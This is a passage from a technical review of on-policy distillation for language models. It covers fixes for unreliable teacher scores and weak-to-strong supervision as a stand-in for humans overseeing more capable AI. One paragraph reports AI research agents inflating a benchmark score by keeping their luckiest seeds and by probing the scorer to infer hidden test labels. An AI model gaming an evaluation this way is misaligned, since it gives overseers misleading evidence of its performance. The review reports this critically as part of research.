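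| Teacher | No repair | Masking | Warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 10.16% | 13.24% | 16.38% |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.41% | 10.92% | – |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 10.49% | 13.07% | – |

With the 4-billion-parameter teacher, masking added 25 correct answers out of 692, 16 of them on the AMC. With the 8-billion-parameter teacher, the student improved on the AMC but got slightly worse on two of the three AIME papers. The gain in accuracy is therefore modest, and the change in behaviour is clearer. Early in training, the masked run looked like the original because few answers were long enough to mask. Later, the masked run recovered while the original stayed collapsed.

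That recovery helps narrow down the cause. The leading technical explanation for the collapse was the mismatch between the two models' stop tokens, which penalizes a student for ending its answer. Masking keeps that penalty, because it leaves only completed answers in the update, and those contain a stop token. If the penalty had been the main cause, the masked run should have collapsed at least as badly. Masking does remove the high scores the teacher gives to repeated text in answers that never end, so those scores probably kept the collapse going. This argument would fail if the student in this run used a stop token that its teacher doesn't penalize.

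Only about 10% of the sampled answers counted towards the loss. If that figure is an average over the whole run, the student spent most of its training generating answers that were masked, and the recovery must have come late. The masked student also learned from far fewer answers than the baseline, although both generated the same number, so extra data can't explain its lead. Smaller updates might explain it. Cui and colleagues average the loss over the batch, so masking nine-tenths of the answers shrinks the gradient, although their optimiser partly compensates for this. Masking a random 90% of answers would show whether the choice of answers matters.

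The warm-up prevented the collapse. The student rarely wrote text that the teacher overrated, so training had little of it to reinforce. But the warm-up also made the student better at mathematics before distillation began, and the baseline received no equivalent training. The difference of 6.22 percentage points therefore reflects both the better starting point and any effect the warm-up had on the teacher's scores.

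### Stopping answers early

If the teacher's guidance gets worse as an answer goes on, the student could stop writing sooner. Scoring tokens doesn't require a final answer, so the method doesn't need complete rollouts. Zhang and colleagues tried a fixed length limit and a limit that grew by nine tokens with every update. They trained two 1.5-billion-parameter students, each with a teacher from the JustRL series, for two passes over the same problems. The table shows accuracy averaged over the 2024 and 2025 AIME and the 2023 AMC, and the hours of training on one eight-GPU machine.

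| Longest answer in training | R1-Distill-1.5B | Hours | OpenMath-1.5B | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15,360 tokens (full) | 54.8% | 29.7 | 73.0% | 39.6 |
| Growing limit | 55.1% | 10.1 | 73.5% | 10.0 |
| 7,680 tokens | 55.1% | 18.1 | 73.7% | 20.0 |
| 3,840 tokens | 55.0% | 10.2 | 73.9% | 10.4 |
| 1,536 tokens | 53.3% | 5.3 | 74.1% | 5.2 |

This comparison favours the baseline, which was given the same problems and 1.6 to 7.6 times the computing time. Scoring the rest of the answer still gained it nothing, except for one student, where it beat the shortest limit by 1.5 points. Early stopping is therefore an excellent way to save computing time, but these results are weaker evidence that late scores are misleading. If the late scores were seriously misleading, leaving them out should have raised accuracy by more than 1.1 points, the largest gain. They seem to have been mostly redundant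 in these runs.

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues isolated the late scores. They had the student write complete answers but trained it on only one tenth of each answer at a time, such as the stretch from 20% to 30%, and masked the rest. Unlike in comparisons of length limits, the answers ran to their natural end and every version used the same share of tokens. The student learned most from early and middle stretches. The benefit shrank as the stretch moved later, and training on late stretches alone could leave the student worse than before training.

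So late scores can do harm, but the harm hardly shows when the student also learns from the earlier scores. One reason may be that ordinary training improves the openings of the student's answers, which makes the text that follows more familiar to the teacher. A student that trains only on the ends of its answers keeps making its old mistakes at the beginning, and the teacher keeps scoring text that follows those mistakes. The experiment therefore probably overstates the damage late scores do in a normal run.

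Zhang and colleagues also checked that the student had learned something general from the short answers. Before training, the student did only slightly better than usual when it continued openings written by the teacher. It did much better after training on its own openings of the same length, and the teacher's openings then no longer helped it. The student had apparently learned the teacher's way of reasoning and applied it to the unscored parts of its answers.

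That won't work for every task. In a simulation where a moving point has to get around an obstacle and reach a target, the student always succeeded when trained on full trajectories or with a growing limit. With a fixed limit, it succeeded 93% of the time when the limit was a quarter of the trajectory and never when it was a fifth. The student learned which way to set off but never saw the teacher's advice on getting past the obstacle. A growing limit is safer when the end of a task requires skills that the beginning doesn't.

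### Special tokens and a wider comparison

Fu and colleagues tested two suspected faults in the score. One is the split formatting tags described earlier. Leaving them out of the score raised the student's average on five benchmarks from 36.4% to 40.7%, with the same data and number of updates.

Most of that gain comes from one benchmark and may be partly luck. On the 2024 AIME, masking raised the student's score from 3 correct answers out of 30 to 8. On the other four benchmarks, the average rose by only 1.2 points. In a separate test with 32 answers to each AIME problem, ordinary distillation scored 20.4%, or about six correct out of 30, so the original score of three seems to have been unlucky. If the baseline's AIME score is changed from 10.0% to 20.4%, its average over the five benchmarks is 38.5%, and masking adds about 2.2 points instead of 4.3.

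The other suspected fault is that each update uses the probability of only one token, the one the student happened to write. Fu and colleagues replaced this with a comparison over the 32 tokens that the teacher considers most likely at each position. They rescale both models' probabilities so that they add up to one over this set $K$, and then compute the reverse KL:

$$\sum_{v \in K} \hat p_S(v)\,\log\frac{\hat p_S(v)}{\hat p_T(v)}.$$

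In the arithmetic example from the beginning, an update against the sampled 5 favours the wrong 24 over the correct 14. If the set contains only the teacher's top two tokens, 14 and 5, an update lowers the raw score of 5, raises that of 14 by the same amount and leaves that of 24 unchanged. This moves the student towards 14 even if it didn't sample 14. The set also partly protects against split tags, because a token with very low probability under the teacher isn't in the set and can't receive a large penalty.

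This version reached 41.7%, and masking special tokens made no further difference (41.5%). But this version also used top-*p* sampling, in which the student draws each token only from the most probable ones, up to a combined probability of 90%, whereas the baseline sampled from all tokens. A separate test on the 2024 AIME, with 32 answers per problem, shows how much this difference in sampling matters.

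| | Unrestricted sampling | Top-*p* sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the sampled token | 20.4% | 21.6% |
| Comparison over the teacher's top 32 tokens | 17.7% | 23.6% |

The wider comparison made the student worse on its own and helped only when combined with restricted sampling, by 2.0 points. This is likely because the rescaled formula leaves out any probability the student gives to tokens outside the set, so it doesn't discourage the student from writing them. When the student does write one, the teacher has to score whatever comes next. Restricted sampling keeps most of those tokens out of the rollouts.

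A small change to the set of tokens had a large effect when Fu and colleagues trained one student on mathematics and household tasks together. Using the teacher's top 32 tokens gave an average of 41.7% in mathematics. Adding the token the student had sampled, if it wasn't already there, lowered the average to 26.9%, below the 28.2% the student scored before training. When the student trained on mathematics alone, the same addition raised the average slightly, from 41.7% to 42.9%. Fu and colleagues treat these comparisons as preliminary. The 15-point change from one extra token per position is larger than any gain from the wider comparison, so it would be unwise to credit those gains to a single cause.

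The benefit also did not appear with another pair of models. Instead of using a single sampled token, Liu and colleagues compared student and teacher over the ten most likely tokens of each, with rescaled probabilities. Average accuracy on six benchmarks fell from 31.6% to 29.9% for a student of 1.5 billion parameters, and from 45.8% to 44.6% for one of 7 billion. Sampling a single token makes each update noisier, but that noise didn't limit these students' accuracy.

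### Clipping and compressing extreme scores

A few very large scores can dominate an update. A split tag can cause one, and so can a mismatched stop token or a genuine mistake. Wang and colleagues tried two ways to limit them. Clipping replaces any score beyond a fixed bound with the bound itself. Log compression replaces each token score $a$ with

$$\operatorname{sign}(a)\,\ln(1 + |a|).$$

A small penalty of −0.10 stays almost the same at −0.095, while −3.00 becomes −1.39 and −6.7 becomes −2.04. The scores keep their order, whereas a bound of −1, for example, would make the last two equal. Both methods leave a score of zero at zero, so a perfect copy of the teacher still receives no push. They change how a student moves toward that point during training, and they can change where it ends up if it is too small to match the teacher exactly.

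Neither method needs extra data or noticeably more computing time, so the comparison with ordinary distillation is fair. The table gives average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks for Qwen3-1.7B-Base.

| Teacher | Ordinary scores | Clipped | Compressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-GRPO | 28.1% | 28.6% | 30.4% |
| Qwen3-4B-GRPO | 26.7% | 28.1% | 26.8% |

The better method depends on the teacher. Wang and colleagues suggest that a much stronger teacher mixes useful signals with more noise, which clipping cuts off and compression preserves. That is possible, but each method has only one clear gain, so chance is hard to rule out. When clipping was used with the smaller teacher, accuracy fell on three of the seven benchmarks, although the paper claims substantial gains on all of them.

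They also report that a Qwen3-1.7B student trained on clipped scores from a 4-billion-parameter teacher beat students trained by other methods with a 30-billion-parameter teacher. On the 2025 AIME, for example, it scored 37.5%, compared with 31.5% for the best rival. The comparison doesn't include the same student and teacher without clipping, so the lead could come from the choice of teacher or the rest of the recipe.

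The modest effects are unsurprising, because the method shrinks extreme scores by the same formula whatever their cause. It reduces the false penalty on a split tag, but also the deserved penalty on the word that begins a mistake.

### Rewarding tokens that keep the teacher confident

Liu and colleagues found that the teacher becomes less confident as the student's text gets longer. Their repair, Lookahead Group Reward, favours tokens after which the teacher predicts the next token with high confidence. Where the student is uncertain, the method tries each of the student's eight most likely tokens and records the highest probability the teacher then gives to any next token. It standardises these eight values by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation, then multiplies each by a weight $\gamma$ to get that token's bonus.

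The printed formula adds this bonus to a loss that training minimises, which would teach the student to lower the teacher's confidence. That confidence rose during training, so the code presumably subtracts the bonus.

The repair raised the average over six benchmarks from 31.57% to 33.18% for the 1.5-billion-parameter student, a gain of 1.61 points, and from 45.78% to 48.35% for the 7-billion-parameter student, a gain of 2.57 points. With eight answers to each problem, the standard error of such a difference from sampling alone is up to about 1.7 points, so the larger gain is suggestive and the smaller one could be chance. The pattern across answer lengths is more interesting, and the figures below show it for the smaller student, averaged over three AIME exams.

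| Longest answer in training | Ordinary distillation | With the bonus | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 tokens | 36.4% | 33.9% | −2.5 |
| 9,000 tokens | 37.2% | 38.8% | +1.5 |
| 16,000 tokens | 37.4% | 38.6% | +1.3 |
| 39,000 tokens | 35.1% | 39.3% | +4.2 |

The bonus hurt with short answers and helped most with the longest ones, which would be expected if it counteracts a problem that grows with length. But the differences have standard errors of up to 2.6 points, so the trend needs to be replicated. The best average was 37.4% without the bonus and 39.3% with it, but the higher score required the student to write much longer answers.

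Both versions trained for 300 updates on the same amount of data, but the baseline used less computing power because the other version's teacher has to evaluate all the alternative tokens as well as the answer. Liu and colleagues describe a method that reduces this work nearly a thousandfold compared with the most naive approach. By their own formula, it still takes about 8.8 times the work of scoring the answer once. They don't show what the baseline would achieve with that extra computing power.

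The idea itself also carries a risk, because the bonus can favour continuing a mistake over correcting it. In the earlier example, a student that has made a mistake can write "So" or "Wait", and only "Wait" leads to a correction. The teacher's scores were −0.10 and +4.61. Suppose the teacher's most likely next token has a probability of 0.90 after "So", because the mistaken calculation continues predictably, and 0.50 after "Wait". With these two candidates and a weight of 1, the bonus is +1 for "So" and −1 for "Wait", so the scores become +0.90 and +3.61. "Wait" still scores higher, but the gap shrinks from 4.71 to 2.71, which weakens the push towards the correction. A large enough weight would reverse the order.

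### Requiring correct answers to score higher

For problems with known answers, developers can compare the teacher's opinion with the facts. Hou and colleagues do this for groups of answers to the same problem. Their method, Uni-OPD, averages the token scores of each answer and requires

$$\min_{\text{correct}} \bar a \;\ge\; \max_{\text{wrong}} \bar a + \delta,$$

where $\bar a$ is the average score of an answer and $\delta$ is a safety margin. If a group fails the test, the method either discards it or shifts the scores until the correct answers are far enough ahead.

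Discarding can remove most of the data, since even a teacher with an AUROC of 0.75 may pass the test in only about 13% of groups. Shifting keeps the data but overrides the teacher's scores in most groups. The rule also doesn't apply to problems that the student always or never solves, so the method falls back to ordinary distillation for those.

With a 4-billion-parameter student and specialist teachers, Uni-OPD averaged 48.7% in mathematics and 63.2% in programming, compared with 44.6% and 59.0% for ordinary distillation. The student also outscored its teachers, which averaged 46.6% and 60.5%. But Hou and colleagues also gave the student more problems of medium difficulty and balanced the number of correct and wrong answers in each group, so the scores reflect those changes too. A rival method called ExOPD, which exaggerates the teacher's preferences and uses no answer key, also beat the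 teachers, with 48.0% and 62.1%, so a student can outscore its teachers without an outcome check.

A later comparison by Gan and colleagues found smaller benefits from Uni-OPD, which improved on ordinary distillation by 1.0, 0.9 and 2.1 points for three students. They trained every method for two passes over the same problems and kept the other settings equal, except those that each method's inventors recommend. Gan and colleagues were promoting their own method, so they had little reason to maximize Uni-OPD's performance. Hou and colleagues likewise had little reason to strengthen their baseline.

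### One answer through a sign filter

Gan and colleagues' own method judges each answer separately, so it needs only one answer per problem. Let $R$ be 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The filter keeps the answer if

$$(2R - 1)\,\bar a \ge 0$$

and drops it otherwise. A correct answer has to score zero or more, and a wrong one zero or less. An answer that passes goes into training with its token scores unchanged. Adding up the token scores instead of averaging them would lead to the same decision, because both have the same sign.

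Suppose the student gets "What is 2 + 3 × 4?" right this time, with these invented probabilities.

| Part of the answer | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 4 | 0.30 | 0.60 | +0.69 |
| = 12 | 0.98 | 0.99 | +0.01 |
| so | 0.80 | 0.20 | −1.39 |
| 14 | 0.97 | 0.99 | +0.02 |

Counting each part as one token, the scores add up to −0.66 and average −0.17. The answer is correct, so $R = 1$ and the test value is −0.17. The filter drops the answer, including the +0.69 that would have trained the student to multiply first, only because the teacher gives a different connecting word a higher probability than "so". If the teacher had given "so" a probability of 0.50, the total would have been +0.25, and the filter would have kept the answer.

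The wrong answer from the beginning, "5 × 4 = 20", has an average score of −0.96. With $R = 0$, the test value is +0.96, and the filter keeps it. Training then applies the useful penalty of −3.00 to the opening 5, and also the slightly positive scores for finishing the wrong calculation.

The results are the most consistent of any repair here. The table shows average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks.

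| Student | Ordinary distillation | Uni-OPD | Sign filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 40.68% | 41.70% | 45.88% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 44.34% | 45.20% | 49.43% |
| R1-Distill-7B | 64.43% | 66.55% | 69.34% |

The gain is about five points each time. It requires the answer key, but no additional generated answers or scoring by the teacher.

It is less clear why the filter works. Gan and colleagues describe it as a way to keep reliable guidance and discard the rest, but it mostly makes the same choices as a much cruder rule, "train only on wrong answers". In their run with Qwen3-8B-Base, 94.25% of answers scored below zero, and among those the filter keeps every wrong answer and drops every correct one. For R1-Distill-7B, 92.46% of answers scored below zero. If the filter dropped answers at the rates Gan and colleagues counted, at least 89% of the answers it kept in the Qwen run were wrong.

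These students learned almost entirely from mistaken answers and did better than with a mixture of correct and mistaken ones, which counts against the idea that a teacher can't usefully score a mistaken answer. The teacher's penalties on wrong answers must have contained useful guidance on average, perhaps because the heaviest penalties fall where the mistake begins. The result also differs from that of Yang and colleagues, whose student did not improve when trained on problems it often failed. Gan and colleagues made their teachers by further training the student's own kind of model with reinforcement learning, and such teachers have helped in almost every study.

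The improvement could have several causes. Dropping correct answers with negative scores may keep training from making good solutions less likely. It may also shift the batch from easy problems to hard ones. Or the improvement may come from giving the remaining answers a larger share of each update. Training on all wrong answers and no correct ones, regardless of score, would show whether the sign of the teacher's score adds anything to the answer key. Dropping a random half of the answers would test whether the amount of data matters.

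The filter also misses some known failures. A wrong answer that ends in a repetition loop has a negative total score, because the teacher assigns a low probability to entering the loop, so the filter keeps the answer, along with any positive scores inside the loop.

### Checking the teacher or the individual token

A developer could also use an answer key to test the teacher, by having it solve each problem alone and leaving out the ones it gets wrong. This guards against a teacher that doesn't know the answer, but a teacher that can solve a problem may still not give useful scores on someone else's attempt. In the critique study described earlier, the teacher's success rate fell to 29% for handoffs late in wrong answers to problems it usually solved alone, and those problems would pass the check.

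Sabbaghi and colleagues weight the teacher's choice of each token by its effect on the reward the student goes on to earn. In their two-step example, the untrained student succeeds 82% of the time overall but only 10% on the difficult route, so choosing that route has an advantage of −72 percentage points, while choosing the safe one has an advantage of +8. Weights based on these advantages stop the student from copying the teacher's preference for the difficult route. If the student always takes the safe route, it succeeds 90% of the time, as often as the teacher.

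This experiment addresses good advice that the student can't yet carry out, a problem that no filter on whole answers can solve. It also requires the most outcome checking. Measuring a success rate of about 50% with a standard error of five percentage points takes 100 completed answers. Doing that directly at every position of a 1,000-token answer would take 100,000, so any practical version has to estimate the effects with less computation or examine only a few positions.

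### How much was tokenisation or noise?

Some of the apparent unreliability comes from mismatched tokens rather than poor judgement of the student's reasoning. The teacher may split a tag into different tokens than the student does, or end its answers with a different stop token. These mismatches are easy to fix but can cause serious problems, such as the runaway answers in the stop-token experiments by Yang and colleagues.

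The experiments by Fu and colleagues give a rough idea of how much such fixes can improve accuracy. Ordinary distillation averaged 38.5% on the five benchmarks, the best-known version of their method 41.8% and the teacher 58.0%. These averages use the more dependable AIME figures, which come from 32 answers per problem. Together, better handling of special tokens, comparing more tokens and restricting the sampling closed about a sixth of the gap to the teacher. The student and teacher have the same size and base model, so a lack of capacity can't explain the remaining gap. The student may have needed more than 400 updates, or the teacher's scores may have been poor guidance in ways these repairs don't address.

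The share would differ for other pairs. A teacher made by training the student further with reinforcement learning usually has the same tokens and formats as the student, so there may be nothing to fix. Fu and colleagues found that the wider comparison still helped with such a pair, raising the success rate on WebShop, a simulated shopping task, from 50.0% to 57.8%. Tokenisation is unlikely to explain that gain, although the restricted sampling may have contributed.

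Repairs that choose between answers generally reported larger gains than repairs that adjust the formula. Masking, warm-up and the sign filter produced gains of three to six points in most of their tests, without changing the teacher's probabilities. Clipping, compression and wider comparisons mostly produced gains of one to three points, and sometimes losses. The studies used different models and benchmarks, so these numbers can't be used to rank the methods. They do suggest that the choice of text the teacher scores matters more than how precisely the software turns the teacher's probabilities into a number.

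These results don't prove that a repaired score is more accurate, because a repair can also raise the student's accuracy by making training more stable or shifting it toward harder problems. Measuring how well the score separates correct from wrong answers to the same problem, before and after each repair, would settle the question with little work.

### Training without an answer key

The margin rule, the sign filter, the check on the teacher and the weighting by reward all need problems with known answers or automatic tests. Mathematics and programming have such problems, but legal advice, essays and open research questions mostly don't. A developer with an answer key could also use it for ordinary reinforcement learning, but the teacher still adds something. Wang and colleagues' base student reached 22.4% with reinforcement learning alone and 26.7% to 30.4% with distillation.

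Without an answer key, developers can correct mismatched tokens, limit extreme scores, warm up the student, keep training answers short and discard those that never end. These methods rely on features that software can detect without understanding the text. They can prevent a loop or a formatting error from distorting the score, but they don't correct the score of a fluent, complete but wrong argument to which the teacher assigns a high probability.

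Even these repairs have depended on answer keys, because researchers chose the length limit, the number of tokens to compare and the weight on the teacher's confidence by measuring accuracy on problems with known answers. When Liu and colleagues used ten times the best weight, their student lost almost ten points on the 2024 AIME. The loss curve can't replace accuracy for choosing these settings, since it looked healthy in the run that Cui and colleagues saw collapse.

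A developer could tune the recipe on mathematics and then apply it elsewhere, but the right settings may not transfer. Stopping after a tenth of the maximum length lost at most 1.5 points in mathematics but failed completely in the obstacle task. Zhang and colleagues could detect that failure because the simulation shows whether the point reached its target. To detect a similar failure in a legal brief, someone would have to read the whole document and know what a good ending looks like.

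## Experiments with a teacher weaker than its student

The experiments so far mostly used a teacher that was better at the task than its student. Developers of the most capable model have no better teacher to use, and people may one day have to supervise AI systems whose work they can't fully check. When the teacher is weaker, an unexpected step from the student could be a mistake or a correct step that the teacher would never have found.

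### Weak-to-strong generalisation

Weak-to-strong generalisation occurs when a student performs better than the weaker supervisor whose labels trained it. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied it at OpenAI as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on correct labels, which gave a ceiling. Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

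$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's accuracy} - \text{weak supervisor's accuracy}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor's accuracy}}.$$

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 80% and the student reaches 72%, the PGR is 12/20, or 0.6. A student that copies its supervisor exactly has a PGR of zero.

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family whose training compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. The results of ordinary training on weak labels depended heavily on the task.

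| Task | What the model predicts | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | One of two answers | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | The best first move | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, over 40% for some pairs of similar size |
| ChatGPT reward modelling | Which reply people prefer | Usually about 10%, almost never over 20% |

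The students also learned some of their supervisors' errors. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then began to fall before it had seen every label once. Stopping training when accuracy peaked would have recovered about 15 more percentage points of the gap on the language tasks, but finding the peak requires correct labels.

One remedy was a confidence loss, an extra term that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions even when they contradict the weak label. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median recovery on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It helped little or did harm when the two models were close in size.

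Burns and colleagues give two reasons why their setup may be easier than having humans supervise models more capable than themselves. First, future models will probably be very good at predicting what people say, which would make human errors easy to imitate, whereas the students in these experiments had never been trained to imitate small models. Second, the students had been trained on human text about many of the tasks, so the supervisor only had to bring out existing knowledge. Abilities beyond the human level might be harder to bring out because no such text describes them.

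### Newer theory and automated research

Two theoretical papers from 2025 help to explain how a student can improve on its labels. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) shows that, under certain assumptions, a student trained with reverse KL outperforms the weak model by at least the amount by which they disagree. A simple version holds if the student can represent the correct probabilities $F^\star$ and any mixture of two predictions it can represent. With $F_W$ for the weak model's probabilities and $F_S$ for those of the best-fitting student,

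$$\mathrm{KL}(F^\star \,\|\, F_S) \le \mathrm{KL}(F^\star \,\|\, F_W) - \mathrm{KL}(F_S \,\|\, F_W).$$

Suppose the correct probability of "yes" is 0.90 for two questions, and the weak model assigns 0.95 to one and 0.60 to the other. If the student represents the two questions identically, it must give both the same probability, and 0.84 minimizes the reverse KL. The average error falls from 0.123 nats for the weak model to 0.014 for the student because the student can't reproduce the difference between the two labels. A student that could reproduce it would copy both labels and be no more accurate than the weak model.

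The student therefore gains only if it has difficulty fitting the weak model's errors. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a compatible conclusion from bounds on the student's error. These bounds imply that the weak model should be accurate and well calibrated, and that the student should not be trained too long on the weak model's labels.

By 2026, AI agents were searching for better training methods. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a 0.5-billion-parameter model to supervise a 4-billion-parameter one on predicting which of two chat replies people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days.

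The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so 0.97 is a less independent result than it looks. Some tried many random seeds and kept the luckiest. Others worked out the correct labels of uncertain test examples by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. But the best method also worked on separate mathematics and programming data, so its success can't have come only from exploiting one test set. A different method, which had reached 0.78, gained only half a point with Claude Sonnet 4.0, a production model, and that gain was within the noise.

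### Labelling fixed inputs and scoring the student's text

In these experiments, the weak model labels a fixed set of inputs, often with a single yes or no, and the student has to infer what the labels have in common. On-policy distillation gives the student less opportunity to do this, because the teacher provides probabilities for every token of the student's text, including when the student tries something new.

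The two methods also differ in how strongly they train the student to match the teacher. In on-policy distillation, the reverse KL for any prefix is lowest when the student's next-token probabilities equal the teacher's. Training on weak labels has a similar optimum in theory, and Burns and colleagues note that a student that perfectly fit unlimited weak labels would have a PGR of zero. In practice, their students made only a few passes over limited data, and the larger ones copied fewer of their supervisors' errors. On-policy distillation keeps training the student to match the teacher, using new answers and new scores.

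For example, suppose a student can solve a problem with a shortcut and gives the shortcut's first token a probability of 0.60. A weaker teacher rarely uses the shortcut and gives that token a probability of 0.02. The token's score is ln(0.02/0.60) = −3.40, a heavier penalty than the −3.00 for the real mistake in the arithmetic example. If trained to the optimum, the student would use the shortcut only 2% of the time.

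### Reverse distillation

Li and colleagues used R1-Distill-1.5B to teach JustRL-1.5B, a model produced by training R1-Distill-1.5B with reinforcement learning. The student's accuracy fell almost exactly to its level before the reinforcement learning.

The next experiment used R1-Distill-7B as the teacher, which is slightly stronger than the student, JustRL-1.5B. The student's performance fell to about the same level as in the previous experiment, along a nearly identical curve. A teacher that is no worse at the task can therefore still undo a student's progress if it lacks the behaviors the student learned in reinforcement learning.

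Li and colleagues infer that the two teachers give nearly the same probabilities on the student's text. Similar accuracy curves don't prove this, but the starting divergences measured by Zhao and colleagues support it, because R1-Distill-7B was much closer to R1-Distill-1.5B than JustRL-1.5B was. A perfect copy of R1-Distill-7B would have scored higher than the student did at the start. The student seems to have lost its own way of solving problems without becoming able to use the larger model's.

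The same thing happens when the student is larger than the teacher. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used JustRL-1.5B, which scores 51.3% on AIME 2024, to teach R1-Distill-7B, which starts at 56.7%. The student fell to about 50%, so its PGR would be slightly negative for any ceiling above the teacher's score.

### Learning from the change in a weak teacher

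Feng and colleagues then kept the same weak teacher but changed what the student learned from it. They compared JustRL-1.5B with its own earlier version and scored each token by how much reinforcement learning had changed its probability:

$$r_t(v) = \log p_T(v \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log p_{\text{ref}}(v \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Here $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the teacher's probability before reinforcement learning, and $v$ is any token the student might write next. Suppose the teacher in the earlier example gave the shortcut a probability of 0.01 before reinforcement learning and 0.02 after it. The ordinary score is −3.40, but the change in log-probability is ln 2, or +0.69, so training now encourages the shortcut.

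Theory gives a reason to treat this change as a reward. Many forms of reinforcement learning maximize a reward $r$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the starting model. The optimal model multiplies the starting probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. The logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the starting model's therefore equals $r/\beta$ plus a constant for each prompt. A real teacher only approximates that optimum, so its change also includes side effects of training.

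Feng and colleagues add a penalty for moving away from the untrained student. If $p_0$ is that student's distribution, the target at a single prefix is

$$p_{\text{target}}(v) \propto p_0(v)\left(\frac{p_T(v)}{p_{\text{ref}}(v)}\right)^{c},$$

where $c$ sets the strength of the change. With $c = 1$ and only one alternative to the shortcut, the target probability for the shortcut is 75%, compared with 2% in ordinary distillation.

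| | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak teacher, before and after reinforcement learning | 28.5% → 51.3% | 24.0% → 37.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, before and after learning from the change | 48.3% → 58.3% | 36.8% → 43.2% |
| R1-Distill-7B | 56.7% → 63.1% | 40.5% → 48.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.5% → 77.6% | 65.6% → 68.8% |

Two of these students were already better than the teacher, and both still improved. The small model's reinforcement learning seems to have strengthened behaviors that larger models also show, but too rarely. Burns and colleagues similarly hoped that a weak supervisor would only need to bring out knowledge a strong model already has.

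Each transfer took about four hours on eight GPUs, not counting the teacher's own training. In a separate comparison, training the teacher took about 160 hours on 32 GPUs, while training the 7-billion-parameter student directly took about 320 hours. The method saves the most training time when a suitable pair of small models already exists.

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026, *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation*) construct the target distribution explicitly and use it as the teacher. At a single prefix, this distribution has the same form as the formula above. Their 8-billion-parameter student scored 17.0% on four mathematics competitions before training, and it learned from a 4-billion-parameter specialist that scored 48.8%. The student reached 46.5% with ordinary distillation and 51.8% with the constructed teacher. The specialist was smaller than the student but far better at the task, so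 this experiment does not test a less able teacher.

Yu and colleagues also tested a teacher weaker than its student. They took the difference between the distributions of two ordinary models, one with 4 billion parameters that scored 14.9% and one with 0.6 billion that scored 1.7%. Adding this difference to the student's own distribution raised the student's score from 17.0% to 23.0%. On programming tasks, the gain was only 1.2 points.

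The change can be misleading on text unfamiliar to both versions of the teacher. If the probability of a token rises from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-6}$, the token scores +4.61, although both versions would almost never write it. Feng and colleagues found that a higher average reward from the teacher's change didn't reliably come with higher accuracy, and that the best penalty for moving away from the untrained student differed from pair to pair.

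### Letting an outcome check set the direction

Park, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*, don't use the teacher's change as a target either. Their student learns from an outcome check, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, and the teacher's change only affects the size of part of each update. Let $g_t$ be the push that the outcome check gives to the raw scores of all tokens at position $t$. Let $d_t$ be the change that reinforcement learning made to the weak teacher's raw scores there, centred on zero and scaled to length 1. The update becomes

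$$\tilde g_t = g_t + \lambda\,(d_t \cdot g_t)\,d_t,$$

with $\lambda = 0.5$ by default. This makes the part of the push that lies along the teacher's change 1.5 times as large and leaves the rest alone.

In the arithmetic example, the student gives the opening tokens 5, 24 and 14 probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. If it writes the correct 14 and receives a reward of 1, the outcome check pushes their raw scores by −0.60, −0.30 and +0.90. If the teacher's training had raised 14 and lowered 5 by the same amount, the pushes would become −0.98, −0.30 and +1.28, and the student would learn to prefer 14 over 5 faster.

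A teacher whose training had raised 5 and lowered 14 would produce the same update, because reversing $d_t$ also reverses the sign of $d_t \cdot g_t$. The teacher only indicates which comparison between tokens matters, and the outcome check determines which side is raised. In practice, Park and colleagues gradually introduce the extra push against the teacher's change during the first part of training, so a mistaken teacher can still do some harm early on.

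The table shows their results in percent. The figures for trained students are averages over five checkpoints, so they reflect how fast the students learned as well as the final level they reached.

| Task | Student before | Teacher | Reinforcement learning alone | Ordinary distillation | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26.0 | 38.7 | 39.4 | 39.4 | 51.9 |
| Logic and number puzzles | 5.0 | 44.6 | 41.8 | 42.8 | 55.2 |
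| Programming | 27.7 | 38.1 | 35.8 | 38.5 | 40.1 |
| Visual tool use | 54.8 | 67.7 | 64.4 | 65.6 | 67.5 |

In all four cases, the student started with a lower score than its smaller teacher. Ordinary distillation therefore helped at first, but in mathematics and the puzzles the student's score then levelled off near the teacher's. With the new method, the student kept improving. On Knights and Knaves, a logic puzzle about liars and truth-tellers, a teacher that was right 29% of the time helped its student reach about 88%.

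Park and colleagues also compared their method with the two that learn from the teacher's change alone. Their method averaged 60.8% on three tasks, against 49.2% for the method of Yu and colleagues and 37.8% for that of Feng and colleagues. The comparison favours the new method because only its student had an outcome check. The other two methods also kept the settings from their original papers, although both are sensitive to the strength of the change.

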